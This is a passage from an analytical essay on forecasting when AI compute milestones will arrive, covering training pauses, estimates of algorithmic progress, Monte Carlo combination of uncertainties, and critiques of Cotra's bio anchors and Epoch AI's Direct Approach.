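Anthropic's delay was longer and still in force in early December. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. In his essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks and attributes it to a higher standard of security and alignment rather than to any incident. According to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*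 (UA.News, 2026), smaller experiments continue and will recover part of the lost time, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

Six weeks hardly matters for a forecast of the frontier, though it may matter for Anthropic's position in the race. Amodei calls it very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. If they had stopped all growth for that time and the company had recovered none of it, its pace for the year would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.65 OOM, which is well inside Epoch AI's interval for the fitted slope.

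Even this probably overstates the effect. The largest training run sets the frontier, so one company's pause lowers it only if that company was about to set the record. OpenAI's pauses also concerned reinforcement learning, which many compute estimates don't include. Data centre construction also continues while training is paused. If the supply of chips is what limits growth, a developer that waits six weeks can start on a slightly larger cluster and return to the previous trend. If each generation of models instead depends on lessons from the last, the whole trend is delayed by six weeks.

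Safeguards can use compute even without a pause in training. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If a similar overhead applied to an entire training budget, the largest run it allows would shrink by 0.08 OOM, as much as it would from a six-week pause.

Long or repeated pauses across the industry would matter more. If every leading developer stopped for three months a year and recovered none of the time, growth would slow from 0.70 to 0.53 OOM a year, or 3.4 times a year. Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run, which could make stops of some length routine for every developer. A forecaster can model this by drawing the frequency and length of pauses at random on each simulated path, but the only examples from 2026 are a handful of voluntary pauses, which don't show how long a mandatory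 one would last.

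## Algorithmic progress: part of the requirement or part of the pace

Forecasters usually count better training data as algorithmic progress, along with better model designs and training procedures. They can account for this progress either by lowering the compute requirement each year or by assuming that the frontier advances faster.

Let a be the rate of algorithmic progress in OOM per year, and X0 the requirement with the algorithms of the base year, when t = 0. After t years the requirement has fallen to X0 − a·t. Alternatively, the requirement stays at X0 while the frontier's effective compute, whose logarithm is x(t) + a·t, rises to meet it. The two conditions for reaching the milestone are the same inequality with one term moved across:

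x(t) ≥ X0 − a·t is equivalent to x(t) + a·t ≥ X0

Either way, the gap closes at g + a OOM a year. Using effective compute is often more convenient because the forecaster doesn't have to redraw the requirement distribution every year.

Mixing the two conventions counts the same progress twice. Suppose a milestone needs 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and algorithms improved by 0.5 OOM a year, or 2.5 OOM by 2025, which lowers the requirement to 10^29.5 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took 10^26.7 FLOP, or 10^29.2 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. The gap is 2.8 OOM under either convention (29.5 − 26.7 or 32 − 29.2), and closing it takes 2.3 years at a combined pace of 1.2 OOM a year. A forecaster who compares the requirement for 2025 algorithms with effective compute in 2020 terms gets a gap of only 0.3 OOM (29.5 − 29.2) and expects the milestone in three months.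 A forecaster who makes the opposite mistake and ignores the progress since 2020 gets a gap of 5.3 OOM (32 − 26.7) and a wait of 4.4 years.

An old base year also makes the effective compute of current frontier models uncertain. Grok 4's effective compute in 2020 terms is about 10^29.1 FLOP if algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year, and 10^31.7 if they improved by a factor of 10. Restating the requirement for 2025 algorithms only moves this uncertainty into it, unless the forecaster can estimate the requirement afresh from current models.

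### How fast algorithms improve

Effective compute is hard to measure because it involves a run that never took place: nobody in 2012 trained a model on the scale of 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters (N) and data (D) count for more in later models:

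N_eff = N × exp(α′·(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × exp(β′·(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is the base year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates of improvement. Because training compute is roughly 6·N·D, the two rates add up to the growth of effective compute at fixed physical compute. The compute needed for a given accuracy in predicting text halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

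The fit assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any date. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by one of the study's authors. The article also uses updated data to give a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

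The 2024 study covered only pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, captured some of the gains from post-training by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, which they related to training compute, F:

C = k·ln F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, used because the models in a family differ in size but share algorithms and data. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

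Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only four models per family. The Llama 2 family implies progress of 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 family implies 20 times. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the higher figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, their range is 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports a similar calculation using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given probability. The result was about 3.5× per year.

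The highest estimates are of catch-up progress, meaning how quickly other developers can reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, he fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year in an average weighted by his own judgement, a figure he rounds to 60.

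The lines for individual scores give rates from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and some are fitted to only two or three models. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, though algorithms hadn't improved that much in a week. A commenter suspected that a few inefficient models like Grok 3 explained the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model and still got 16 and 44 times a year, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

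Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The first developer to reach a milestone doesn't have a more capable model to learn from. A forecast of when a milestone will first be reached therefore shouldn't use the catch-up rates of 16 or 60 times a year, though they might be useful for forecasting how soon others could copy it.

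| Estimate | Growth per year | OOM per year | Range (OOM per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pre-training) | 2.7× | 0.43 | 0.25–0.80 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (time horizon) | 3.5× | 0.55 | 0.29–1.57 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (benchmarks) | 6× | 0.78 | 0–1.70 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter (best guess, with post-training) | 10× | 1.00 | 0.30–1.70 |
| Scher (catch-up, median) | 16× | 1.21 | – |
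| Scher (catch-up, weighted average) | 57× | 1.76 | – |
| Physical training compute, for comparison | 5× | 0.70 | 0.60–0.78 |

Even without the catch-up figures, central estimates of algorithmic progress range from well below the growth rate of physical compute to well above it. The newsletter's 80% interval is 1.4 OOM a year wide, nearly eight times the width of the 90% interval for physical compute. For example, the gap might be 5.3 OOM, with the requirement stated for current algorithms. If algorithms improve 1.0 OOM a year, the wait is 3.0 to 3.3 years across the interval for physical compute. If physical compute grows 0.70 OOM a year, the wait is 2.2 to 5.3 years across the interval for algorithms. For forecasts of a few years, algorithmic progress is probably a larger source of uncertainty about the pace than physical compute.

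Figures of 3 to 4 times a year are common, but they support each other less than their similarity suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: the 2024 study's figure, a guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and an estimate from the falling price of running models, which concerns the cost of using a model rather than training it.

### Why the rate may not carry over

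All these rates describe progress in abilities that models already have. Developers improve fastest at what they can measure, and some tune their models to popular benchmarks in ways that don't help with other work. According to Epoch AI, Cotra lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress partly for this reason, and Davidson made a similar argument. Epoch AI's calculator for the Direct Approach multiplies the rate in computer vision, 0.4 OOM a year, by a "domain transfer multiplier", because progress towards a transformative model may be faster or slower. Nobody can measure that multiplier until such a model exists.

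Rates differ widely even within one field. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or 0.23 OOM a year. The calculator's 0.4 OOM comes from a later study of the same image-recognition test, which used a statistical model instead of tracking a single level of performance. Ho and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 100 algorithm families across computer science, in which many had stagnated while others had improved enormously.

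The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations, and compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16. Each additional OOM of compute thus added about 0.42 OOM to the efficiency gain. If that continued at larger scales, compute growth of 0.70 OOM a year would produce 0.29 OOM a year of measured algorithmic progress, even with no new innovations.

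Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the scale of 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data. Innovations that help equally at every scale contributed only 2.6-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, spreads this 2.6-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 0.04 OOM a year, a tenth of the other rates he considers. These results come from experiments below 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers at least four OOM.

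If they hold, much of the historical rate should be left out of a forecast whose requirement already assumes transformers. A transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM of the same size grows with scale, but the requirement already includes that advantage. Only improvements researchers have found since the base year should count towards a.

Better data may explain much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 (a Chinese model) came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would imply a million-fold gain between them. Epoch AI's newsletter finds this hard to explain by changes in design alone and attributes most of the improvement to better data, including text written by other models. An early example of distillation kept 97% of a model's abilities with 3% of the original training compute. For gains of this kind to continue up to a new milestone, developers would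 have to make suitable data for abilities that no model yet has.

### If compute growth slows

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so slower growth in compute could slow algorithmic progress too. Whitfill and colleagues work out what follows if compute is the only input that matters:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ how much additional experiments help. Dividing by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to stay steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiments and training keep constant shares of a developer's compute, then

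a = (λ/β) × g

and the combined pace is g × (1 + λ/β). Halving the growth of compute halves everything.

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, physical growth of 0.70 OOM a year would come with another 0.67 OOM a year from algorithms, and a gap of 5.3 OOM would take 3.9 years to close. With physical growth of 0.35 OOM a year, closing the gap would take 7.8 years if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, as they assume, but 5.2 years if it continued at 0.67 OOM a year.

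To apply the model to METR's measurements, they need time horizon to follow a power law in effective compute. If it does, plotting log time horizon against log training compute should give a straight line for any family of models with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same across families. They checked this on Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inferring most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on an inefficient mix of parameters and data. The relationship was linear over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top.

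They don't consider this decisive, as it comes from only two families. It also doesn't test the main assumption, because a power law linking compute to time horizon is just as compatible with algorithms that improve regardless of compute. They acknowledge that the data can't distinguish their model from others with the same property.

For the forecast, they estimated OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and converted it into FLOP. For 2026 to 2030 they used OpenAI's projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They then held growth at the 2029–2030 rate and assumed FLOP per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

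The model then predicts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, whereas the simple trend gives 2029. At 80% reliability, the model's date for the same horizon is seven years later than the trend's. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress they require comes after 2028. The authors call the scenario primarily illustrative, and the projections are now more than a year old.

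Two of their checks show how much the result depends on the model's form. Adding human researchers as a second input makes little difference, because halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But if the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

Efficiency would plausibly keep improving on fixed compute. Even in this model, freezing E slows progress only gradually. With λ = 1, λ/β = 0.95 and an initial rate of 0.67 OOM a year, efficiency would still improve by 0.9 OOM in the five years after a freeze, compared with 3.3 OOM at the old rate.

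The strict version of the model also fits recent history poorly. It treats the growth of time horizon as constant, but Tadepalli reports METR's doubling time as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. Ho and colleagues find a similar acceleration in their benchmark score, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Growth in frontier training compute didn't speed up to match. Growth in experimental compute may have, and the new reasoning methods may have given a one-time boost, so this is evidence against strict proportionality rather than for complete independence. Epoch AI also notes in its newsletter that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data was the reason.

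Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses DeepSeek-V3 as a real example of what is possible when compute is held fixed. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer can do a great deal with a modest training run, but DeepSeek was partly catching up, and other companies had already demonstrated with larger runs what was achievable.

More research labour could also make up for missing compute, especially if AI systems do much of the research. Tadepalli reports two conflicting estimates by Whitfill and Wu of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity is 2.58 when all research compute is counted, which means labour can readily replace compute. It is about zero when only experiments at the scale of the largest models are counted, which means extra researchers would achieve little without more compute.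 Some methods, such as reasoning training, support the second estimate. Reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, so researchers needed large models to learn that it worked.

A forecaster who accepts neither extreme can split the rate into a part that continues regardless and a part that depends on compute growth:

a = a0 + r × g

Whitfill and colleagues set a0 to zero, while extrapolating the two trends separately means setting r to zero. If the 0.67 OOM a year of algorithmic progress is split equally between the two parts, halving compute growth lowers the combined pace from 1.37 to 0.85 OOM a year. At that pace, the 5.3 OOM gap takes 6.2 years to close.

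## Combining the two uncertainties into a distribution of dates

Each waiting time so far was calculated from a single requirement and a single pace. A forecaster who has a distribution for each can combine them into one curve that shows the probability that the milestone has arrived by any given date. From here on, x(t) is the logarithm of the frontier's effective compute, measured relative to the same base year as the requirement distribution, and the pace g includes algorithmic progress.

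### Averaging over paths

If the forecaster knows the frontier's path, the calculation takes one step. The milestone has arrived by time t if the requirement X is no higher than x(t), and the probability of that is the height of the cumulative curve F at x(t):

P(arrival by t) = F(x(t))

If several paths are possible, F gives a different answer for each, and the overall probability is their average:

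P(arrival by t) = p1·F(x1(t)) + p2·F(x2(t)) + …

Here p1 is the probability of path 1, and so on. When the paths form a continuous range, a Monte Carlo simulation does the averaging. Most programs also draw a requirement for each path and count how often the frontier has passed it. This gives the same answer apart from random error. With 10,000 draws and a probability near 50%, that error is about half a percentage point.

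Both versions assume that the path and the requirement are independent. They also date the milestone to when the frontier passes X, so any delay in building the system must be added to that date.

The blogger Nostalgebraist examined how the 2100 probability in Cotra's model depends on how much cheaper hardware can become. With no improvement, the probability is 34%, because spending still grows and algorithms still improve. It is 52% if hardware improves by a factor of about 860, 66% at 86,000 and 78% at 8.6 million. The probability rises by six or seven percentage points per OOM throughout, which is the slope of F. One critic called the output nonsensical after taking the 34% as the figure for a 144-fold improvement, which made another factor of six seem to add 18 points. Those 18 points actually come from almost three OOM of improvement.

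### The chance in any one year

Write f(x) for the probability per OOM at x. In a short time dt the frontier moves g·dt OOM and so passes a probability of f·g·dt. Dividing by the probability that the milestone has not arrived yet gives the hazard, per year:

hazard = f(x) × g ÷ (1 − F(x))

A LessWrong commenter, who disclosed that Cotra was his wife, summarized her distribution as "around 5% probability per OOM of compute" and converted this to a couple of percent per year. The conversion implies a pace of about 0.4 OOM a year. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 give the same pace, with spending on the largest run doubling every two years, the price of compute halving every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halving the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years.

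The same distribution implies a higher yearly chance when effective compute grows faster. Suppose 30% of the probability lies below the current frontier and each further OOM holds 5%. If physical compute grows 0.70 OOM a year and algorithms add 0.50, the hazard is 0.05 × 1.2 ÷ 0.7, or 8.6% a year.

If growth slows, the hazard falls in proportion. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from a careers charity updated in October 2026, argues that the annual probability of AI able to contribute to AI research will fall substantially if such AI has not arrived before 2028–2032. One reason is the supply of chips. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, the compute available for training would grow by about 50%, or 0.18 OOM, a year.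 In the example above, the hazard would drop to about 5% if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and to 2.2% if their progress slowed in proportion to compute.

The argument holds only if the probability per OOM stays roughly flat. If X is log-uniform from 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP, the probability that the next OOM is enough, given failure so far, is 10% at 10^27 and 25% at 10^33. The pace could then fall from 0.70 to 0.28 OOM a year without lowering the yearly probability. Someone who thinks the milestone must be close if it has not arrived by 2030 therefore has less reason to expect the yearly probability to fall.

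### What an uncertain pace does

If the frontier starts at 10^27 FLOP and advances at a combined pace of 0.7 OOM a year, it covers 1 OOM of that log-uniform distribution's range after 1.4 years, 5 OOM after 7.1 years and 9 OOM after 12.9 years. These are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the arrival date.

Now suppose the pace is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.7 or 1.1 OOM a year, which leaves the average at 0.7. The 10th and 50th percentiles don't change, but the 90th rises from 12.9 years to 23.3. By then the two faster paces have covered the full 10 OOM range and the slowest has covered 7, so the chances of having reached the required compute are 100%, 100% and 70%, which average 90%.

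The early dates also move if log10 X follows a bell curve, for example one with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 2, with the frontier again at 10^27.

| Years from now | Pace 0.3 | Pace 0.7 | Pace 1.1 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0% | 7.4% | 19.8% | 9.7% |
| 7.1 | 7.7% | 50% | 92.3% | 50% |
| 12 | 24.2% | 95.5% | 100% | 73.2% |

Including uncertainty about the pace raises the probability of reaching the required compute within three years from 7.4% to 9.7%, but lowers the probability of reaching it within twelve years from 95.5% to 73.2%. The 10th percentile moves from 3.5 years to 3.0, and the 90th from 10.8 years to 20.2.

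The curvature of F accounts for both results. Where F is straight, a fast path gains exactly as much probability as an equally likely slow path loses, so the average stays put. Below the peak of a bell curve F bends upwards, and the fast path gains more than the slow one loses. Above the peak F flattens, and the slow path loses more. The log-uniform F is straight until it reaches 100%, where it bends sharply, so only the late dates change. For a modest spread, the change in probability is approximately

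½ × F″(x̄) × Var(g) × t²

where x̄ is the frontier's average position at time t and F″ is the curvature there. After three years in the bell-curve example this comes to 2.4 percentage points, close to the actual 2.3.

In the log-uniform example, uncertainty about the pace raises the average wait from 7.1 to 9.5 years. The wait is a distance divided by the pace, so slow paces lengthen it more than equally likely fast paces shorten it. A forecast that gives only a mean date therefore moves later whenever the forecaster allows for more uncertainty about the pace, even if the median is unchanged.

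Uncertainty about the pace can also make the yearly hazard fall, even if the pace never slows. In the log-uniform example, the hazard as estimated today falls from about 19% per year after nine years to 5.5% after fifteen, because the milestone can still be unmet after fifteen years only if the pace is 0.3. This fall reflects what the forecaster doesn't know now. A forecaster living through those years would learn the pace much earlier by watching the frontier.

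### Cotra's fixed path

Cotra used the one-step formula, treating the compute requirement as uncertain but giving price, spending and algorithmic progress a single path each. Her template spreadsheet starts in 2025 with $1 billion spent on a training run, which buys 4×10^26 FLOP at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar. Spending then grows until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. By 2050 that would be about $500 billion, enough to buy roughly 10^32.3 FLOP before accounting for better algorithms.

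Scott Alexander's first essay on the report, *Biological Anchors*, gives the resulting probability that a developer could afford the final training run as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the model's probability for 2050 as about 46%. Cotra guessed that the reasons to expect the technology earlier and those to expect it later roughly cancelled out, and she rounded her median to 2050. These forecasts date from 2020 and are no longer a guide to when the milestone will arrive.

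In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), Barnett objected to the fixed path. Cotra had said that she spent most of her time on the compute requirement and that her other forecasts were much more tentative. But she entered those forecasts as single numbers, so the final curve left out their uncertainty. Barnett thought a curve that included it would be much wider. Before the report, he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he didn't think the report gave much reason to narrow that range.

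He also thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic. The price of compute had recently been halving about every 3.5 years, whereas Cotra expected it to halve every 2.5 years for half a century. Using 3.5 years instead would slow the growth in compute per dollar by 0.034 OOM a year, or about 0.9 OOM between 2025 and 2050. At six percentage points per OOM, the probability for 2050 would drop by about five points.

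One reader replied that Barnett's main point should raise his probability of AI by 2030, since adding uncertainty to Cotra's distribution makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. The table above supports this if the centre stays where it was. But Barnett also wanted a slower central path, which makes early arrival less likely, so the net effect depends on how large the added spread is compared with the shift. In the bell-curve example, lowering all three paces by 0.1 OOM a year reduces the three-year probability from 9.7% to 7.6%, almost what it was with a known pace of 0.7.

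Leaving the path fixed was somewhat excusable. Cotra said on the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that her estimate of the compute required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, so an error of one order of magnitude in the path by 2050 looks tolerable by comparison. As Barnett acknowledged, she also ran a sensitivity analysis and concluded that the most aggressive plausible median was 2040 and the most conservative was 2080. A reader who saw only the final curve could not recover that forty-year range.

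Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the same criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He called the model overconfident because it treated the rates at which compute prices fall and algorithms improve as constants, and argued that they should be distributions that change over time. Astral Codex Ten adds that if the model had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input.

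That seems right only if the distribution had been wide enough. Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years correspond to 0.09–0.15 OOM a year, and a modest spread around those values would still have given almost no weight to the 0.43 OOM a year that Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models. Sampling an input carries the forecaster's stated uncertainty through to the dates, but it doesn't correct a range that was too narrow.

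### Fixed requirements and an uncertain path

In 2022, Epoch AI instead fixed the requirement and used its 10,000 simulated compute paths to estimate when compute would pass the median requirements of Cotra's anchors. For a fixed requirement X, the probability of arrival by time t is the share of paths with x(t) at or above X.

| Requirement | Median crossing date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest anchor | August 2030 | January 2029 to May 2038 |
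| Median anchor, about 10^34.4 FLOP | August 2046 | June 2039 to July 2060 |
| Highest anchor | May 2072 | January 2057 to June 2089 |

The interval for the median anchor runs from seven years before the central date to fourteen years after it. Much of this asymmetry comes from uncertainty about when the slowdown will occur, and dividing by the pace extends the late side further.

Each row shows when the milestone would arrive if the compute requirement were known for certain, so no row is a forecast by itself. A full forecast would average over the possible requirements, weighting each by its probability. Even the median row is only a rough substitute for that average, because the anchors' crossing dates are more than forty years apart.

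The median crossing in 2046 is weaker support for Cotra's 2052 than the closeness of the dates suggests, because the two models make different assumptions. Epoch AI's median path reaches 10^35.3 FLOP in 2050 from physical compute alone, about a thousand times more than Cotra's. Cotra's path makes up the difference with algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI left out. With algorithmic progress added at about Cotra's rate, Epoch AI's median path would pass the median anchor around 2040.

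### The Direct Approach simulation

In the simulation that Epoch AI published with the Direct Approach in 2023, each run, called a rollout, first draws a compute requirement from the distribution that Epoch AI had already shrunk and updated on past failures. It then draws the inputs that determine the frontier's path.

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Growth in spending | 146–246% a year (80% interval) |
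| Highest share of world output spent on one run | 0.0137–1.46% (80% interval) |
| Algorithmic progress in computer vision | 0.244–0.775 OOM a year (80% interval) |
| Multiplier for carrying that rate over to transformative models | Median 0.66 |
| Limit on total algorithmic progress | Median 5.2 OOM |
| Gains from specialised hardware | Median 0.10 OOM a year, up to 250-fold in total |

For every year, the program works out algorithmic efficiency A, investment I in dollars and FLOP per dollar F. The milestone has arrived in the first year in which

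A × I × F > T

where T is the requirement in FLOP with 2023 algorithms. (In this formula F is not the cumulative curve, and T is not a waiting time.) The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of rollouts that satisfy the condition.

FLOP per dollar depends on a chip's speed and how long it stays in use. Epoch AI assumes a chip's lifetime in years is 1.2 ÷ (r + 0.1), where r is the yearly growth in chip speed. Owners would therefore replace chips after three years if speeds grew 30% a year, and after twelve if speeds stopped growing. The program multiplies a chip's speed by its lifetime and divides by a price of $5,000, which gives 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023.

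In one example rollout, spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows 196% a year, the middle of the interval, which would bring it to $121 billion in 2030. If developers will spend at most 0.14% of world output on a run, the ceiling is about $197 billion by then, and Epoch AI's formula for approaching it lowers the spending to $91 billion. If FLOP per dollar rises by 0.2 OOM a year, a round figure for this example, it reaches about 10^19, and the run uses about 10^30 FLOP. Algorithms improving at 0.4 × 0.66 OOM a year add 1.9 OOM, for an effective total of 10^31.8. The same calculation for 2029 gives only 10^31.0, so a requirement of 10^31.4, as in the earlier example, counts as met in 2030, while a requirement of 10^33 would be met only after 2030.

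Across all rollouts, the probability was 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The 10th percentile was 2025, the median 2029 and the 90th percentile 2084. Epoch AI warned that these figures came from an extrapolation and were not its authors' overall view. The first tenth of the distribution has now passed without the milestone, so someone who otherwise kept the curve would put the probability of arrival by 2030 at (57 − 10) ÷ 90, or 52%.

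The percentiles imply an average yearly chance of arrival, given no arrival so far. If S_start and S_end are the probabilities of no arrival by the start and end of a period of n years, the yearly chance over that period is 1 − (S_end ÷ S_start)^(1/n).

| Forecast | Period | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020–2031 | 1.0% |
| Cotra | 2031–2052 | 2.8% |
| Cotra | 2052–2100 | 1.9% |
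| Direct Approach | 2023–2030 | 11% |
| Direct Approach | 2030–2050 | 5% |
| Direct Approach | 2050–2100 | 1% |

The Direct Approach follows the pattern that 80,000 Hours describes, in which most of the probability falls within a few years of fast growth, before limits on spending, algorithms and specialised chips slow that growth. The remaining rollouts also tend to have very high requirements or slow paths. Cotra's yearly probability instead rises at first, because her compute frontier starts in the thin lower part of the requirement distribution and moves slowly towards the thicker middle.

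The published inputs of the Direct Approach come from different versions. In the appendix, spending growth follows a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points. This gives an 80% interval of 34% to 91%, which Epoch AI replaced in October 2023, according to its update log. The appendix's distribution for algorithmic progress matches an interval of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, which Epoch AI had dropped in July 2023.

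The outdated figure for spending growth, 62.7% a year, equals 0.21 OOM a year, while the middle of the newer interval is 0.47. Over the seven years to 2030, the difference adds up to 1.8 OOM, before the ceiling on spending reduces it. If Epoch AI's headline results came from the newer inputs, a reader who rebuilt the model from the appendix would get later dates.

Two of the printed formulas also appear to contain mistakes. One takes the larger of the accumulated hardware gain and the 250-fold limit, but applying a limit means taking the smaller. The other divides by the ratio of one year's chip speed to the previous year's instead of by the growth rate, which would give chips a life of ten months when speeds rise 30% a year. The code may well be correct, and it is a better starting point than the printed formulas for reproducing the results.

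In January 2024, Epoch AI stopped rescaling the curve to reach 100% in 2100, a change in presentation that mattered as much as some of the inputs. Rescaling had made every figure conditional on arrival this century. Applied to the results above, it raises the probability for 2030 from 57% to 63%. It also moves the 90th percentile from 2084 to before 2050, because the original curve reaches 91% in 2100 and passes 90% of that, about 82%, before mid-century. Late percentiles from different models are comparable only if the models treat the possibility of no arrival in the same way.

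### Measuring what each uncertainty contributes

To find out how much one input adds to the spread of dates, a forecaster can fix it at a central value, let the others vary and compare the result with the full model. For the log-uniform example with three possible paces, the percentiles in years are:

| What varies | 10th | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and pace | 1.4 | 7.1 | 23.3 |
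| Requirement only (pace 0.7) | 1.4 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| Pace only (requirement 10^32) | 4.5 | 7.1 | 16.7 |

The early tail comes entirely from uncertainty about the requirement, since fixing the pace doesn't change the 10th percentile. The late tail comes from uncertainty about both the requirement and the pace. The interval is 11.4 years wide when only the requirement varies, 12.1 when only the pace varies, and 21.9 when both vary. Because the first two widths don't sum to the third, the full width can't be divided neatly between the two uncertainties.

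How much one input spreads the date depends on the value at which the forecaster fixes the other. Uncertainty about the requirement alone spreads the date over 26.7 years if the pace is fixed at 0.3, but over only 7.3 years if it is fixed at 1.1. A fairer test repeats the calculation at several fixed values and averages the results.

For a constant pace there is also an exact split, because the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction:

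log T = log(X − x0) − log g

If the requirement and the pace are independent, the variances of the two terms add up to the variance of log T, where T is the waiting time. In this example the requirement contributes 78% of that variance and the pace 22%. Leaving out the uncertainty in the pace makes the 90th percentile more than ten years earlier, so a small share of the variance is a poor reason to ignore an input if late dates matter.

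Hobbhahn's revision of Cotra's model shows what happens when someone changes many inputs together.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Time for compute prices to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's computation relative to the brain (median) | +1 OOM | −0.5 OOM | −1 OOM |
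| 10th percentile | ~2032 | ~2025 | before 2025 |
| Median | ~2052 | ~2036 | ~2032 |
| 75th percentile | ~2085 | ~2052 | ~2038 |

The best guess moves the median by 16 years. The table doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes, but they can be estimated roughly. Faster algorithmic progress adds about 0.1 OOM a year, or 1.6 OOM between 2020 and 2036. Lowering the model's computation by 1.5 OOM also lowers its number of parameters, so under Cotra's formula the requirement for the horizon anchors falls by 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7 OOM. Slower hardware progress offsets only about 0.1 OOM. Hobbhahn also shifted weight between the anchors, so the change in the requirement probably accounts for more of the move than the change in pace.

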